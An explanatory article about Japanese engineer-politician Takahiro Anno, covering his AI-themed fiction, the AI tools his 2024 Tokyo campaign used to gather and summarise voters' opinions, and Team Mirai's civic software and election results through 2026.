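# Takahiro Anno on AI, digital democracy and Japanese AI policy

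## Anno's career as an engineer and his fiction about AI

Takahiro Anno (安野貴博, born 1 December 1990) is a Japanese AI engineer, science fiction writer and politician. He leads Team Mirai ("Team Future"), a party he founded in May 2025, and he won a seat in the upper house of Japan's parliament that July. His politics centre on using AI to collect many citizens' opinions and work them into policy. Before entering politics, he ran companies that sold language software to businesses, and he wrote fiction about AI and automation.

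Much of his political work relies on large language models, which are AI systems that are trained on text and can converse, summarise and sort written opinions. Developers build one by having it predict the next word or word fragment across an enormous body of writing and adjusting its internal numbers when it gets the answer wrong. They then train it further to follow instructions. The sorting is especially useful to a politician because people can describe the same complaint in many ways. A language model can group their comments by meaning, while software that only matches keywords will miss much of the overlap.

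Japan's parliament, the Diet, has two houses. The lower house, the House of Representatives, has 465 members and is more powerful, because its choice of prime minister and its version of the budget prevail when the houses disagree. The upper house, the House of Councillors, has 248 members who serve six-year terms, with half of the seats up for election every three years. In elections to either house, voters cast one vote for a candidate in their local district and another under proportional representation, which gives parties seats according to their share of the vote. Small parties depend on the proportional vote because a party whose support is spread thinly rarely wins a district. Cliffipedia's *Team Mirai* puts the party's proportional vote in July 2025 at 1,517,890, or 2.6%. The upper house fills 50 proportional seats at each election, so 2.6% equates to 1.3 seats, and Team Mirai won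 one, which went to Anno.

### Education and companies

Anno studied in Yutaka Matsuo's laboratory at the University of Tokyo's School of Engineering. Asia Times (2026) describes Matsuo as a specialist in AI, web engineering and deep learning. His laboratory aims to "unravel the mysteries of intelligence" and to create an equivalent of Silicon Valley. Anno's career followed the second, commercial aim more closely.

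Anno graduated in 2014 and went to work for Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy. He was also the engineer for a comedy duo made up of a human and Pepper, a humanoid robot. The duo passed the first round of the M-1 Grand Prix, a national contest for stand-up comedy, in 2015 and 2016.

In 2016 Anno became head of BEDORE, which made chatbots and other dialogue software for businesses. Asia Times calls him its founder, though BEDORE was a subsidiary of PKSHA Technology, an established developer of algorithms for companies. Two years later he co-founded MNTSQ, which applies AI to legal work such as contracts. Two large Japanese law firms, Nishimura & Asahi and Nagashima Ohno & Tsunematsu, invested in it, and its customers included Mitsubishi Corporation and Hitachi. Both companies faced a similar engineering problem, which was to turn loose human language into something an organisation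 could act on. The software that Anno later took into politics does this with comments from citizens.

He also studied at the Royal College of Art in London and graduated in 2022 with a degree in AI art. On his return he joined a working group on digital legislation at the Digital Agency, the ministry-level body in charge of digitising Japanese government. In May 2023 he and other AI specialists met Fumio Kishida, then prime minister, and he showed him an AI imitation of Kishida's voice. GovTech Tokyo, which upgrades the capital's digital systems, made him an adviser in November 2024, a few months after he ran for governor of Tokyo.

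### *Circuit Switcher*

After one of Anno's short stories won a prize in 2019, an editor at Hayakawa Publishing, a leading Japanese publisher of science fiction, approached him about writing a novel. Hayakawa published the novel, *Circuit Switcher*, in January 2022. The game designer Hideo Kojima recommended it, and Anno joined the Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers of Japan the same year. The book received the Excellence Award, which ranks below the Grand Prize, in the ninth Hayakawa SF Contest, although some short biographies say it won the contest. KADOKAWA, which published the first volume of a manga version in April 2026, names the award correctly in the announcement carried by Washinmura's *Comic Adaptation of Takahiro Anno's AI x Mystery Masterpiece!* (2026).

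Anno's *サーキット・スイッチャー* (2022) is set in a near-future Japan where fully autonomous cars have spread rapidly. The president of a company that develops driving algorithms is in his own autonomous car when a stranger calling himself Mukallaf attacks and confines him. Mukallaf demands that the authorities close the Tokyo expressway on which the car is travelling, and says a bomb in the car will explode if they refuse. The National Diet Library's catalogue entry for the novel identifies the road as the Central Circular Route, a ring that a car can circle indefinitely. KADOKAWA's synopsis ends without revealing the man's aim.

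His name, *mukallaf*, is a term from Islamic law for a person of full age and sound mind, who is therefore responsible for his actions. A fully autonomous car has no such driver, and the captive president is the closest equivalent.

When a human driver swerves and kills someone, other people judge a reaction that took a second or less. The makers of a fully autonomous car decide how it will behave months or years before a crash, and their decision applies to every car that runs the same software. In *自動運転車とトロリー問題* ("Self-driving cars and the trolley problem"), Satō (佐藤) gives an example of such a rule. The car brakes hard to avoid a collision and steers left or right if braking will not be enough. If steering cannot prevent a collision either, it takes the direction that does the least harm. Satō then imagines this car on a one-way street, with another vehicle driving toward it the wrong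 way.

Suppose the car on Satō's street carries three passengers who will all die if it stays in its lane, and the only way it can turn is toward a pedestrian. One death is less harm than three, so the car turns and the pedestrian dies. The driver who came the wrong way caused the emergency, and most people would blame him for it, but he did not choose who would die. The passengers chose only to ride in the car. A programmer wrote the instruction that sent the car onto the pavement, but had no particular victim in mind and was probably following someone else's specification. The others who might be responsible are the company that approved the rule and sold the cars, whose president is the hostage in Anno's novel, and the state that allowed those cars on the road.

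The president could say in his defence that his company wrote the rule for everyone. Nobody knows beforehand whether they will be the pedestrian or a passenger, and a rule that keeps deaths low improves the odds for people who both walk and ride in these cars. That argument is less convincing to someone who walks everywhere, since that person carries the risk and gets little of the protection. A carmaker also has a commercial reason to favour its customers, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether it had done so.

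The programmer might add that he made the decision long before the crash, without knowing who would be there. But the hijacker also fixed a rule in advance, that the bomb would go off if the road stayed open. Nobody would excuse him because he had set his terms beforehand and left the rest to the authorities, so the delay between a choice and its effect cannot excuse the programmer either. The programmer's intentions give him a better excuse. The hijacker uses the danger to people's lives to get what he wants, whereas the programmer foresees that someone may die and would much prefer that nobody did.

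Philosophers call this excuse the doctrine of double effect, which holds that a person may sometimes cause a harm that he foresees but does not intend. Satō discusses it together with the objections of Philippa Foot, the British philosopher who introduced the trolley problem in 1967. In her example, the driver of a runaway tram can stay on a track where he will kill five people or steer onto one where he will kill one. Foot thought he should steer towards the one, but she thought the difference between negative duties, such as not injuring people, and positive duties, such as helping them, explained this better than double effect. The driver will injure somebody on either track, so he should injure as few people as he can. Someone who kills a healthy person to get organs for five patients is injuring one person to help others, and Foot held that the duty not to injure is generally stronger.

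Her distinction gives a different answer from the harm-minimising rule in the case of the three passengers. The wrong-way driver has put them in danger, so saving them counts as help, while running down the pedestrian counts as injury. The car should therefore stay in its lane, even though more people will die. One could object that a carmaker owes its passengers more than a stranger would, because it sold them the ride as safe. But the company had to adopt one of these views, deliberately or not, before the car left the factory, and a president who called the pedestrian's death simply an accident would be leaving that out.

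Satō also discusses self-sacrifice, where the least harmful course kills the car's own occupant. A human driver can choose to die for a pedestrian, but a programmer who writes that choice into a car makes it for someone else, usually without being at risk. In Anno's plot, however, the head of the company behind the algorithm is the person in danger inside the car.

The law can deal with part of the problem by separating civil from criminal liability, as Satō does. A court can make a manufacturer compensate a victim's family without finding that any one person behaved badly. Punishment is much harder to assign. If the software worked as designed, nobody was careless at the moment of the crash, and the decision behind it may have passed through engineers, managers, lawyers and a ministry. A thriller can let one man in the car represent all of them, but a real prosecutor would have to show what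 that man had decided himself.

A fair objection to all this is that cars will rarely face a clean choice between two sets of victims. Programmers make far more consequential decisions about ordinary driving, such as how much room to leave a cyclist or how fast to pass a parked van. Each of these decisions shifts a little risk from one group of people to another on every trip. But they are also fixed in advance, so somebody still has to answer for them, and people are less likely to demand an answer because the decisions are less dramatic.

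Anno favours self-driving cars, although *Circuit Switcher* could be read as a case against them. According to Asia Times, he argues that a nationwide infrastructure for autonomous driving should be a key national strategy, partly because Japan is short of truck, bus and taxi drivers and has a growing number of elderly drivers. He estimates that it could add the equivalent of about 3 million workers to a shrinking labour force.

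### Short stories and the link to politics

Anno came to Hayakawa's attention through "Continuous Integration", his first published fiction. It won an Excellence Award in the sixth Nikkei Hoshi Shinichi Award, a competition for short stories written from a scientific perspective. He was one of seven winners from 1,564 entries in the general category, according to Dentsu-ho's *The 6th Nikkei "Hoshi Shinichi Award" Ceremony* (2019). The article's automatic English translation gives his surname as "Yasuno". Across all categories, entrants had used AI to create five stories that year, none of which passed the first round of judging.

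The title of Anno's story comes from continuous integration, a software engineering practice in which programmers merge their changes into a shared version of a program, often several times a day, and run automatic tests on each merge to catch mistakes while they are still small. The story applies this idea to sport. *Debugging democracy* (2026), a profile of Anno in The Economist, describes its main character as a figure skater who uses software-development methods and AI to optimise athletic performance.

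AI also features in Anno's later fiction. "Pure Human Art" appeared in the February 2023 issue of *S-F Magazine*, soon after he finished his degree in AI art, and "Secret Prompt" appeared in the Hayakawa anthology *AI and SF*. A prompt is the written instruction a user gives a language model. His second novel, *松岡まどか、起業します* ("Madoka Matsuoka Starts a Company"), is about an AI start-up, a kind of business he knew from experience.

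The Economist's writer connects Anno's skating with his politics, remarking that he wants to bring "the same engineering mindset to government". In that profile, Anno discusses other people's fiction rather than his own. He says many Japanese see AI as a partner because they think of Doraemon, the friendly robot helper of an anime series, and not the Terminator. He counts this attitude among Japan's advantages in automating its economy. It may well make people more willing to try AI, but they can still want to know whom to hold responsible when a machine does harm.

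Anno first put his own ideas to voters in 2024, when he ran for governor of Tokyo at 33. *Team Mirai and Democracy* (Schneier on Security, 2026) reports that he attracted attention for his views on the role of technology in democracy and for his heavy use of AI to engage with voters.

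## The 2024 Tokyo campaign and how broad listening works

Anno announced on 6 June 2024, a month before the vote, that he would run for governor of Tokyo without the backing of a party. He came fifth of 56 candidates, with 154,638 votes in the Tokyo election commission's official count. The incumbent, Yuriko Koike, won with 2,918,015, followed by Shinji Ishimaru, a former mayor (1,658,363), the opposition politician Renho (1,283,262) and Toshio Tamogami, a retired air force general (267,699). Hirokazu Nishio, an engineer who worked on the campaign, puts Anno's share at 2.3% in *Digest of Anno team blog in 2024 Tokyo gubernatorial election*. He calls Anno's total the highest ever for a candidate in their thirties, and for anyone with neither a supporting organisation nor experience in elected office.

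Two days after the vote, Anno told the TBS programme news23 that television had not covered him for even one second. He complained that broadcasters had no clear criteria for who counted as a major candidate, according to Nishio's summary in *The TV didn't cover it for a second*. The Tokyo Shimbun newspaper, however, profiled him alongside Koike and Ishimaru in a series on the main candidates, according to a post in *日記2024-06-25* (2024) ("Diary, 25 June 2024").

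Broadcasters did have a practical difficulty, because many of the record 56 candidates wanted only to disturb the race or gain something from it, according to the Foreign Correspondents' Club of Japan's *Policy wasteland* (2024). But editors also misjudged the serious contenders. Sasada (笹田), of Nihon University, writes that the established media framed the election as Koike against Renho, but Ishimaru came second after clips of his street speeches spread online.

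### Broad listening and its Taiwanese origins

Broad listening means using software, now mostly AI, to collect and organise the opinions of many people so that a politician or government can take them in. The name plays on broadcasting, in which one speaker reaches a large audience. Nishio, in *Broad Listening, TTTC, Digital Democracy, and Plurality*, describes it as the reverse, with many people speaking to one listener. Radio made it easy to speak to a million people, but reading a million replies took a great deal of work until software could do much of the sorting.

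Anno took the idea from Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister. In *Plurality*, a book about technology that helps people cooperate across their differences, Tang and the economist Glen Weyl argue that AI can make broad listening possible. Tang writes that Anno decided to run after the two spoke online. Schneier and Sanders (2026) recount in *Rewiring Democracy Now* that Tang had helped establish vTaiwan, a decentralised consultation process outside government, and then built Join, its successor inside government.

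vTaiwan made much use of Polis, a website where people write short statements and vote on each other's. The software puts people with similar voting records into groups and looks for statements that do well in every group. To rank a statement, it multiplies the levels of support in the different groups. Suppose there are two groups of equal size. A statement that 90% of one group and 10% of the other support scores 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, while a statement that half of each group supports scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Both have the same number of supporters, but the second ranks higher because its support crosses the divide. *Community by Design* (2025) praises the goal of this measure but calls the formula "largely ad hoc".

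Polis depends on people voting, but much of what people write about politics comes without votes, and Anno's campaign needed a way to read it. On 13 May 2024 Anno contacted Nishio, who had published the Japanese translation of *Plurality* and who introduced him to Haruyuki Seki, a civic technologist. The three exchanged ideas on 23 May, and Seki then brought up a tool called Talk to the City. Nishio recalls in *Late May 2024, a turbulent time* that he tried it on a set of public comments about AI and copyright and had a result by the end of the month. Anno announced his candidacy a week later.

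### Turning comments into a map

Talk to the City is an open-source tool that groups many written comments by meaning and uses a language model to label and summarise each group. The AI Objectives Institute, a non-profit, developed it. On 12 June, Anno published a report from the tool about reactions to his candidacy, and on 15 June he published another about issues under discussion in the Tokyo Metropolitan Assembly.

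The tool first has a language model split each comment into single claims, since people often raise two matters at once. It then turns each claim into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that claims with similar meanings get similar numbers. These lists are too long to plot, so UMAP reduces them to a few numbers while trying to keep similar claims close together. HDBSCAN looks for clusters, which are areas where claims lie close together. Nishio's page on the tool, *Talk to the City*, names both techniques. Finally, the language model uses claims from each cluster to write a label and a summary for it. The reader gets a map on which every dot is a claim.

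In an invented example, five people write to a candidate about nurseries. Person A raises two matters, so the five comments produce six claims. Each claim's position is also invented, and has only two numbers to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Person | Claim | Position |
|---|---|---|
| A | Nurseries close too early | (9, 1) |
| A | Nursery fees are too high | (1, 9) |
| B | Nurseries should stay open until nine | (8, 2) |
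| C | My son's nursery shuts before I finish work | (9, 2) |
| D | Fees take a third of my pay | (2, 9) |
| E | Longer nursery hours would drive out exhausted staff | (7, 3) |

E works in a nursery and disagrees with A, B and C. But her claim is about the same subject as theirs, so it lies only 1.4 units from B's claim and 7.8 from D's. If the tool makes two clusters, it puts her claim with the demands for longer hours. The language model may then label that cluster "Nurseries should stay open later", and a candidate who skims the report will think that four people out of five want this, when one of the four opposes it. With other settings, the software might leave E's claim out of both clusters as an outlier. Her claim might get its own cluster, but only if someone set the tool to look for smaller groups.

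Readers who look closely may still find E's words on the map. The AI Objectives Institute's *Process Card* (2024) describes the tool's purpose as producing clear summaries that let readers zoom in on individual opinions. Whoever runs the tool can change the number of clusters, suggest themes and rewrite the instructions to the language model. Those instructions affect what the model finds. *Regular Hearing AI Development* (2025) reports that when Nishio's team later analysed questions voters had put to Anno's AI avatar, the default instruction pulled out opinions instead of questions.

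The institute tested Talk to the City on interviews with formerly incarcerated people in Michigan. Reviewers removed 4.91% of the 529 claims or flagged them as inaccurate or miscategorised. After corrections, the share they had to remove was 2.84%. In other reports, up to 10% of the extracted opinions were duplicates or filed under the wrong topic. These rates cover only the claims the tool extracted, not those it missed. They would not reflect E's problem either, because the tool recorded her claim accurately and filed it under the right subject.

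Anno and Nishio discussed another weakness in September 2024. Nishio explains in *Putting a place where good discussions can take place after visualization* that people who looked at the campaign's map had nowhere to discuss it. He thought the map should be the start of a discussion. In the nursery example, B might change his mind if E could tell him about the staff, but the tool gives them no way to talk.

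### The manifesto and the AI avatar

Anno posted his manifesto on GitHub, a site where programmers store code and propose changes to it. Anyone with an account could suggest exact words to add or remove, other people could comment, and Anno's team accepted or rejected each change. He accepted 87 changes during the campaign, some of which Schneier and Sanders describe as technical updates rather than substantive policy changes. Few voters know how to use GitHub, and in 2025 his party introduced Idobata, a chatbot that files such proposals for people.

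During the campaign, Masatoshi Adachi, who describes himself as an early promoter of similar projects in Japan, argued that GitHub suits discussions of method better than discussions of values. Nishio quotes his post in *Discussion of methodology vs. value equation*. Someone who spots an impractical rule in a childcare subsidy can propose better wording, and most readers may agree that it is an improvement. But better wording will not settle a disagreement about whether the city should spend the money on children or on the elderly, so Anno has to choose, as a politician with a paper manifesto would.

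When Schneier and Sanders asked Anno for an example of a meaningful change he had adopted, he chose a July 2024 proposal by GitHub user sumersummer800 to publicly fund the vaccination of pregnant women against respiratory syncytial virus (RSV). RSV is common and can be dangerous to babies, and vaccination during pregnancy lets a mother pass antibodies to her child. The user could see the change in Anno's platform after one day.

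Schneier and Sanders add that the proposal became "actual policy in Japan" nineteen months later. Nineteen months from July 2024 is February 2026, but their article came out on 11 January, so they either miscounted or were dating a change still to come. They offer no evidence that Anno had any part in the national decision. He had lost the election, and his manifesto concerned Tokyo, whereas the national government sets the country's vaccination programme. The episode better supports a smaller claim, that a stranger could get a specific medical proposal into a candidate's platform within a day.

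The campaign also built "AI Anno", an animated avatar that answered questions about the manifesto. Voters could type questions under a YouTube livestream that ran day and night, as an outside developer describes in *Technical Notes on "AI Anno" in the Tokyo Gubernatorial Election*, or they could telephone. *The Birth Story of AI Anno*, a summary of a discussion among the avatar's developers, explains how the system produced its answers. It searched its stored information for relevant passages and filtered the results. GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, then wrote an answer, which the system checked for hallucinations, or false statements presented as fact. The system could also interject while it worked so that people did not have to wait in silence.

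Schneier and Sanders report that the avatar answered 8,600 questions over a 17-day livestream, while the developers give a figure of about 7,400 in 16 days. An extra day at the average rate would add only about 460, so either the last day was unusually busy or the two counts cover different things. The team could also learn from each question what somebody wanted to know and use that to revise the manifesto. The campaign thus worked as a loop in which clusters of comments led to changes in the manifesto, and the avatar's answers based on it prompted further questions.

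### Who takes part and what the summaries leave out

People who send comments to a candidate choose to do so, so they probably care more about politics than other voters, and those who use GitHub are likely to know more about software. Pollsters try to avoid this bias by choosing whom to ask. After the election, the Tokyo election commission sent a questionnaire to 4,000 voters, and 1,809 replied. Even then, 87.9% of those who answered said the election had interested them, although turnout was only 60.62%, which suggests that less interested people were less likely to reply. A campaign that takes comments from anyone can expect a much stronger bias. The AI Objectives Institute lists a sufficiently representative sample among the conditions for using Talk to the City, and Anno's campaign did not have one.

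AI can add its own distortion when it summarises opinions. For *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), researchers collected 3,000 written opinions from Americans, 300 on each of ten questions, and had 18 language models summarise them. The summaries systematically under-represented minority views. The researchers scored the summaries with another model, which they trained on 3,600 human assessments and tested on 900 others. In that test, its scores had a correlation of about 0.48 with people's own, where 1 would be perfect agreement, so the finding is more reliable as a general pattern than as a measure of any one summary. The 18 models included GPT-5, which is newer than the GPT-4 that Talk to the City used by default in 2024. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) describes a related bias, in which a speaker's prominence in an AI summary depends on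 when they spoke in a debate, regardless of what they said.

Anno accepts that his tools can be biased in both ways. He told Schneier and Sanders that he therefore uses them to find a wide range of views and become more aware of what his constituents think, not to count votes.

This partly answers the problem of self-selection, because the case for an RSV vaccine does not depend on how many people proposed it or whether they resemble the average voter. But Anno cannot find a view that nobody sends him. The telephone line made the avatar available to people who do not use YouTube, and supporters in their sixties to nineties who tried the system praised its answers as logical and natural. They were already supporters, though, and the hardest people to reach are those who would not think of contacting a candidate.

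His reply is much weaker on distortion in the summaries. Losing one comment in a hundred barely changes an estimate of what percentage of people favour longer nursery hours, but someone looking for unfamiliar views may lose the only comment that contains the view he needs. Anno would have to check for such losses, for example by having people read the outliers and a random sample of the original comments. That would take far less time than reading everything.

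Other users may also confuse finding views with counting them. Tokyo's government later used broad listening for its long-term strategy, with support from Anno as an adviser to GovTech Tokyo. The government describes its analysis of 27,915 opinions as a way to learn what Tokyo residents care about, but a footnote defines "residents" as everyone who sent an opinion, wherever they live. Anno's slides for the Cabinet Secretariat describe a tool that other legislators could consult as public opinion. They also suggest combining it with Japan's digital identity system so that each person could cast one vote. An identity check would stop anyone voting twice, but the result would still exclude the views of people who didn't take part. The AI Objectives Institute says identity-validated voting is not an intended use of Talk to the City.

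### What 154,638 votes can show

*Community by Design* credits Anno's listening system with taking him from political unknown to more than 150,000 votes in a month. The vote total can't prove that the system was responsible, because nobody knows how he would have done without it. Even if each of the 8,600 questions came from a different person who then voted for him, those people would account for less than 6% of his votes. His other supporters may have liked the idea of a candidate who listens, his policies, or the fact that he was a young engineer new to politics. His team also used conventional campaign methods such as posters and flyers.

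Other candidates' results do not make the method look decisive either. Ishimaru won more than ten times as many votes as Anno with the help of video clips, a form of broadcasting. Koike's campaign also had an AI avatar, "AI Yuriko", but few people would credit it with her victory.

Anno's support was also uneven across Tokyo. About 80% of his votes came from the 23 central wards, compared with 67% of Koike's. He received 12 votes for every 100 of hers in Bunkyo, where the University of Tokyo has its main campus, but fewer than 3 in Adachi, on the city's northern edge. He had planned to take AI Anno to the island of Oshima during the campaign to show that technology could serve people wherever they lived. He received 25 votes in the town there, and Koike received 2,065. These figures are consistent with an appeal to a particular kind of urban voter, but they don't cover who took part in his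 consultations.

There is better evidence that the process produced a respectable manifesto. Waseda University's manifesto institute gave Anno's manifesto the highest score, 50 points to Koike's 34, according to an Asahi Shimbun report quoted in *Diary 2024-07-01* (2024). But the institute considered his participatory approach, so the score partly reflects the method itself. *Community by Design* says his platform received the "highest approval" of any in the election. If this refers to the Waseda ranking, the approval came from the institute's assessors, not voters.

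### Anno's diagnosis of Join

In February 2025 Anno reported his team's conclusions from a tour of Taiwan, where they met civic technologists. He said that use of Join had shrunk, and that the platform had lost its "star" steward and its engineering support when Tang left government. He therefore argued that his own software must be able to run without a charismatic leader, and that it should be fully automated so that it could keep operating after money for human facilitators ran out. He also thought people would tire of taking part unless they saw their contributions lead to political action.

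GitHub served the last of these aims well in 2024, at least for the few people whose proposals Anno accepted. The campaign was much further from the aim of doing without a leader, since its avatar was a copy of Anno and he had the final say on the manifesto. Nishio had already found that Talk to the City gave people with opposing views no place to talk to each other. Full automation could make this weakness worse by removing facilitators, who cost money but can get those people to talk.

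## Team Mirai's software and elections, 2025 to 2026

Anno launched Digital Democracy 2030 in January 2025 to build politically neutral open-source software for public participation. His slides for a government panel list three tools the project meant to deliver first: an improved version of Talk to the City, a platform where large numbers of people could deliberate, and a dashboard for political funds. According to Schneier and Sanders, philanthropic money paid for the project and volunteers built the tools.

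It became harder for the project to stay neutral in May, when its founder, Anno, also founded a party, Team Mirai. The two were funded separately, and the party later used public subsidies to hire its own engineers. Team Mirai's 2025 manifesto credits the project's volunteers with Kōchō AI (the improved Talk to the City) and Polimoney (the funds dashboard). But some people worked for both. Nishio used Kōchō AI to analyse data for Team Mirai's policy and publicity teams, and after the July election he took a long list of improvements to the tool's regular development meeting, as he records in *Regular Hearing AI Development*. Any party could download the code, but Team Mirai had unusually direct access to the people who maintained it.

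### Two elections

Anno announced the party on 8 May 2025, ten weeks before the upper-house election. According to The Japan Times, he told reporters that he had no organised voting bloc and no backing. He planned to field at least ten first-time candidates, seven in districts and three, including himself, on the national proportional list.

The party's 1.5 million proportional votes that July gave it one seat. Nishio's *Team MIRAI 2025 Various Data* (2025) estimates that it needed about 596,000 more for a second. Proportional voters may write either a party's name or a candidate's, and both count towards the party's total. Anno's name appeared on 239,349 ballots and his two colleagues' names on fewer than 14,000, so about five in six supporters wrote the party's name, though they may still have thought of it as Anno's party.

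Parties with a member in the Diet and at least 2% of the vote qualify for public subsidies. Anno expected Team Mirai to receive 100 to 200 million yen a year, and the party used some of the money to hire engineers.

Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi then called a lower-house election for 8 February 2026. Team Mirai received 3,813,749 proportional votes (6.7%), two and a half times its July total. It had hoped for five seats and won 11, all proportional.

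Team Mirai would have won more seats with a longer list of candidates. The lower house fills its 176 proportional seats in regional blocks, and the party won enough votes for two seats in Kinki, the block around Osaka and Kyoto. But on 3 February it emerged that the candidate at the top of its Kinki list had been a sales manager at alt Inc., an AI company whose executives had been arrested over accounting fraud. The party said it had not known, and withdrew the nomination. The remaining candidates on the list were also running in districts. A candidate who loses a district race can still take a proportional seat, but only with at least 10% of the district vote, and none of them reached that share. The two seats therefore went to the Centrist Reform Alliance and the Japan Innovation Party. Even with its top candidate, Team Mirai would probably have filled only one seat, because nobody else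 on the list qualified.

The party depends entirely on proportional representation, and the number of proportional seats may fall. In October 2026 negotiators from the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) and two other parties agreed on a plan to cut 31 of them from the lower house. Anno opposed the cut because it would make it harder for newcomers and new parties to emerge, according to J-CAST ニュース's *「新人や新しい政党が出てきにくくなる」安野貴博氏、比例31削減に反対* (2026). He welcomed another part of the plan, a formula that would bring each party's seats closer to its share of the vote. His party has an obvious interest in keeping the seats, but his objection applies to any small party, since a party needs a larger share of the vote to win a seat in a block with fewer seats.

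### Idobata and the manifesto

Idobata puts a chat window beside the party's manifesto, where readers can ask what a passage means or argue against it. If a reader has an idea, the chatbot discusses it with them, turns the conversation into a proposed change and files it on GitHub, where they can track it.

Suggestions rose from about a hundred in the Tokyo campaign to about 9,700 for the 2025 manifesto. Schneier and Sanders report that 98% came through the bot and that the party accepted 348, including 190 made through the bot. The party therefore accepted 2% of the roughly 9,500 suggestions made through the bot, and 158 of the roughly 194 made by other routes, or 81%.

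The 81% figure is sensitive to how the bot's share of suggestions was rounded. If the true share was 97.5%, there were about 242 other suggestions and the party accepted 65% of them. If it was nearer 98.4%, the party accepted almost all of them. In either case, the party accepted about 2% of the suggestions that came through the bot, so a suggestion that came by another route was at least thirty times as likely to be accepted.

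Some of this gap probably reflects who used each route. *Team MIRAI 2025 Various Data* reports that Anno's team accepted 85 of 104 proposals (82%) in the 2024 campaign, when everyone had to use GitHub. People who can edit a document on GitHub may also be good at writing precise amendments. Some GitHub users may have been team members, whose changes would be accepted almost automatically. Of the 192 changes accepted by 22 July 2025, 33 concerned the system rather than policy, and outsiders would have had little reason to propose those.

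The bot also made it easy to send a vague idea, or one that somebody else had already sent. When several suggestions overlapped, the policy team sometimes wrote its own version and marked the originals with a "thank you" label. It had used 95 suggestions in this way by 22 July. Even if all of them came from the bot, they would raise the bot's rate only to about 3%.

Time must have mattered too. Reading 9,700 suggestions for two minutes each would take more than 320 hours, or eight working weeks, and the party was only ten weeks old at the election. A good suggestion could easily have failed because nobody had time to consider it properly.

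The bot produced 190 accepted suggestions, more than twice as many as Anno accepted in the whole Tokyo campaign. But if each user made one suggestion, about 49 out of 50 had nothing adopted, and Anno had come back from Taiwan convinced that people tire of taking part when they see no result.

Taiwan's own platform, Join, had a similar rate. According to Team Mirai's manifesto, it received about 10,000 proposals from citizens, of which about 170, or 1.7%, affected policy. Join's record is more impressive because changing government policy is much harder than changing a small party's manifesto. Join also has a public rule that a proposal with 5,000 supporters in 60 days must receive an official reply, whereas Idobata leaves the choice to Anno. The party believes that AI may organise a debate but people must make the final political decisions, so disappointed users at least know whom to hold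 responsible.

Idobata did little to get citizens talking to each other. The typical user spoke to a chatbot and then waited for a decision. In *What happened with the "new section on Advancing the Human Rights Situation?"* (2025), Nishio notes that one suggestion for a new section on human rights drew more than 100 comments, while the others each drew no more than about ten.

The suggestions Anno did not accept still had some use. After the election, Nishio used a language model to list the problems that the writers of all 9,688 seemed to have in mind. It found 18,967, at a cost of $32. In *Policy Pullic Utilization Project* (2025), he argues that the AI should have asked people about these problems during the original conversation. If a parent asks for a subsidy for evening babysitters, the amendment records only the subsidy, but a party that rejects it may still want to know that her nursery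 closes before she finishes work.

Schneier on Security reports that Team Mirai collected more than 38,000 questions and 6,000 suggestions for the February 2026 election. Although the party won far more votes than in 2025, it received fewer suggestions, perhaps because Takaichi called the election at short notice.

### The AI interviewer

Team Mirai uses Mirai AI Interview to collect people's reasons for their views before anyone drafts a policy. The party chooses a topic, sets up the questions and posts a link on social media. The software starts with a broad question and asks follow-up questions based on the answers. The party publishes each session without the person's name.

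Schneier and Sanders describe a 40-minute session on 18 October 2025 in which an AI questioned a respondent about a bill to reduce the size of the Diet. It asked whether the respondent agreed with the reduction and why it would bring parliament closer to the popular will, then whether cutting only proportional seats would make a difference. The respondent had little interest in such details and insisted instead that the Diet had to show the public it could reform itself. A multiple-choice survey would have recorded the respondent's support for the bill but not the reason for it, which had little to do with the size of the Diet.

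An AI-written report condensed more than 36,000 messages from this consultation into 13 findings, with citations to individual sessions. Readers can use the citations to check whether a finding matches what people wrote, but not to find out what the report left out.

By 7 December 2025 the app's dashboard showed more than 8,200 interviews on about 15 topics, totalling about 5,000 hours. That gives a mean of about 37 minutes per interview, although Schneier and Sanders found most conversations short. A few very long sessions can raise a mean, but if seven in ten interviews took five minutes, the other three would have to average about 110 minutes.

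The dashboard may instead be counting time when nobody was typing. The consultation on the size of the Diet took up nearly a third of the total, or about 1,600 hours. If people wrote half of its 36,000 messages, they spent more than five minutes on each reply. The respondent on 18 October replied about two dozen times in 40 minutes, or once every 1.7 minutes, and that was one of the more thoughtful sessions. At that pace, the whole consultation would have taken about 500 hours, so many people probably left the page open and did something else.

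Schneier on Security gives a total of about 8,000 hours by early 2026, and the same doubt applies to it. Even a third of that would be more conversation than one politician could hold in a year of full-time work. The number of replies would still measure participation better than the hours do.

### Tools for other parties and the objections to them

Anno calls Team Mirai a "utility party", meaning one that supplies infrastructure for everyone in politics. In October 2025 the party released Mirai Gikai ("Future Assembly"), a site that gives each bill before the Diet a page with an AI-written summary, its current status, links to news reports and the party's position if it has one. A chatbot answers questions about the bill. The site had 440,000 views in its first two days and has since started taking comments. Anno told HuffPost Korea in August 2026 that his party had based questions in the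 Diet on these comments and that some of the government's answers had changed policy. He acknowledged that one person can post many comments, and plans to address this by linking the site to Japan's digital identity system.

Mirai Marumie shows the party's income and spending in near real time, using data from its bank accounts and credit cards. Ordinarily, the public has to wait for a party's annual report. The software can show only what passes through the linked accounts, so it would miss an undeclared cash payment.

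Other parties have adopted some of the software. The Democratic Party for the People launched its own version of Action Board, an app that gives volunteers points for putting up posters, handing out flyers or reposting the party's content. Anno told Schneier and Sanders that the LDP had agreed to start using Mirai Gikai and the funds display. He says the greatest success would be for other parties and local governments to use his party's systems, and that seats are only a means to this. The LDP's agreement is important by that standard, but it will matter much more if the LDP displays its own accounts.

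Team Mirai also built an AI fact-checker for claims on social media, which Komeito, another party, adopted in 2025. ファクトチェック・イニシアティブ's *ファクトチェック白書 2024* (2024), a white paper from a Japanese non-profit that supports fact-checkers, defines fact-checking as verification by a third party. This is a difficulty for the idea of a utility party, because a political party is not a third party when it checks claims about itself or its opponents. The fact-checker's code is open, so outsiders can look for bias in how it judges a claim. But open code doesn't prevent a party from misleading people with accurate verdicts by checking its critics' claims and not its allies'. An independent body could run the same software and would be much more credible.

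Critics have also found fault with the AI Anno chatbot, which answered more than 24,000 questions during the 2025 campaign. *The Untold Story of Japan's Election* (Chai and Crabtree, 2026) reports that the chatbot's published code contained a list of blocked terms that it would not discuss in detail. Such a block can stop a chatbot from inventing a position the party has never taken, but it also gives voters little information on controversial subjects, where they may most want to know the party's position. The critics could make this complaint because the party had released the code, which is a point in favour of its openness.

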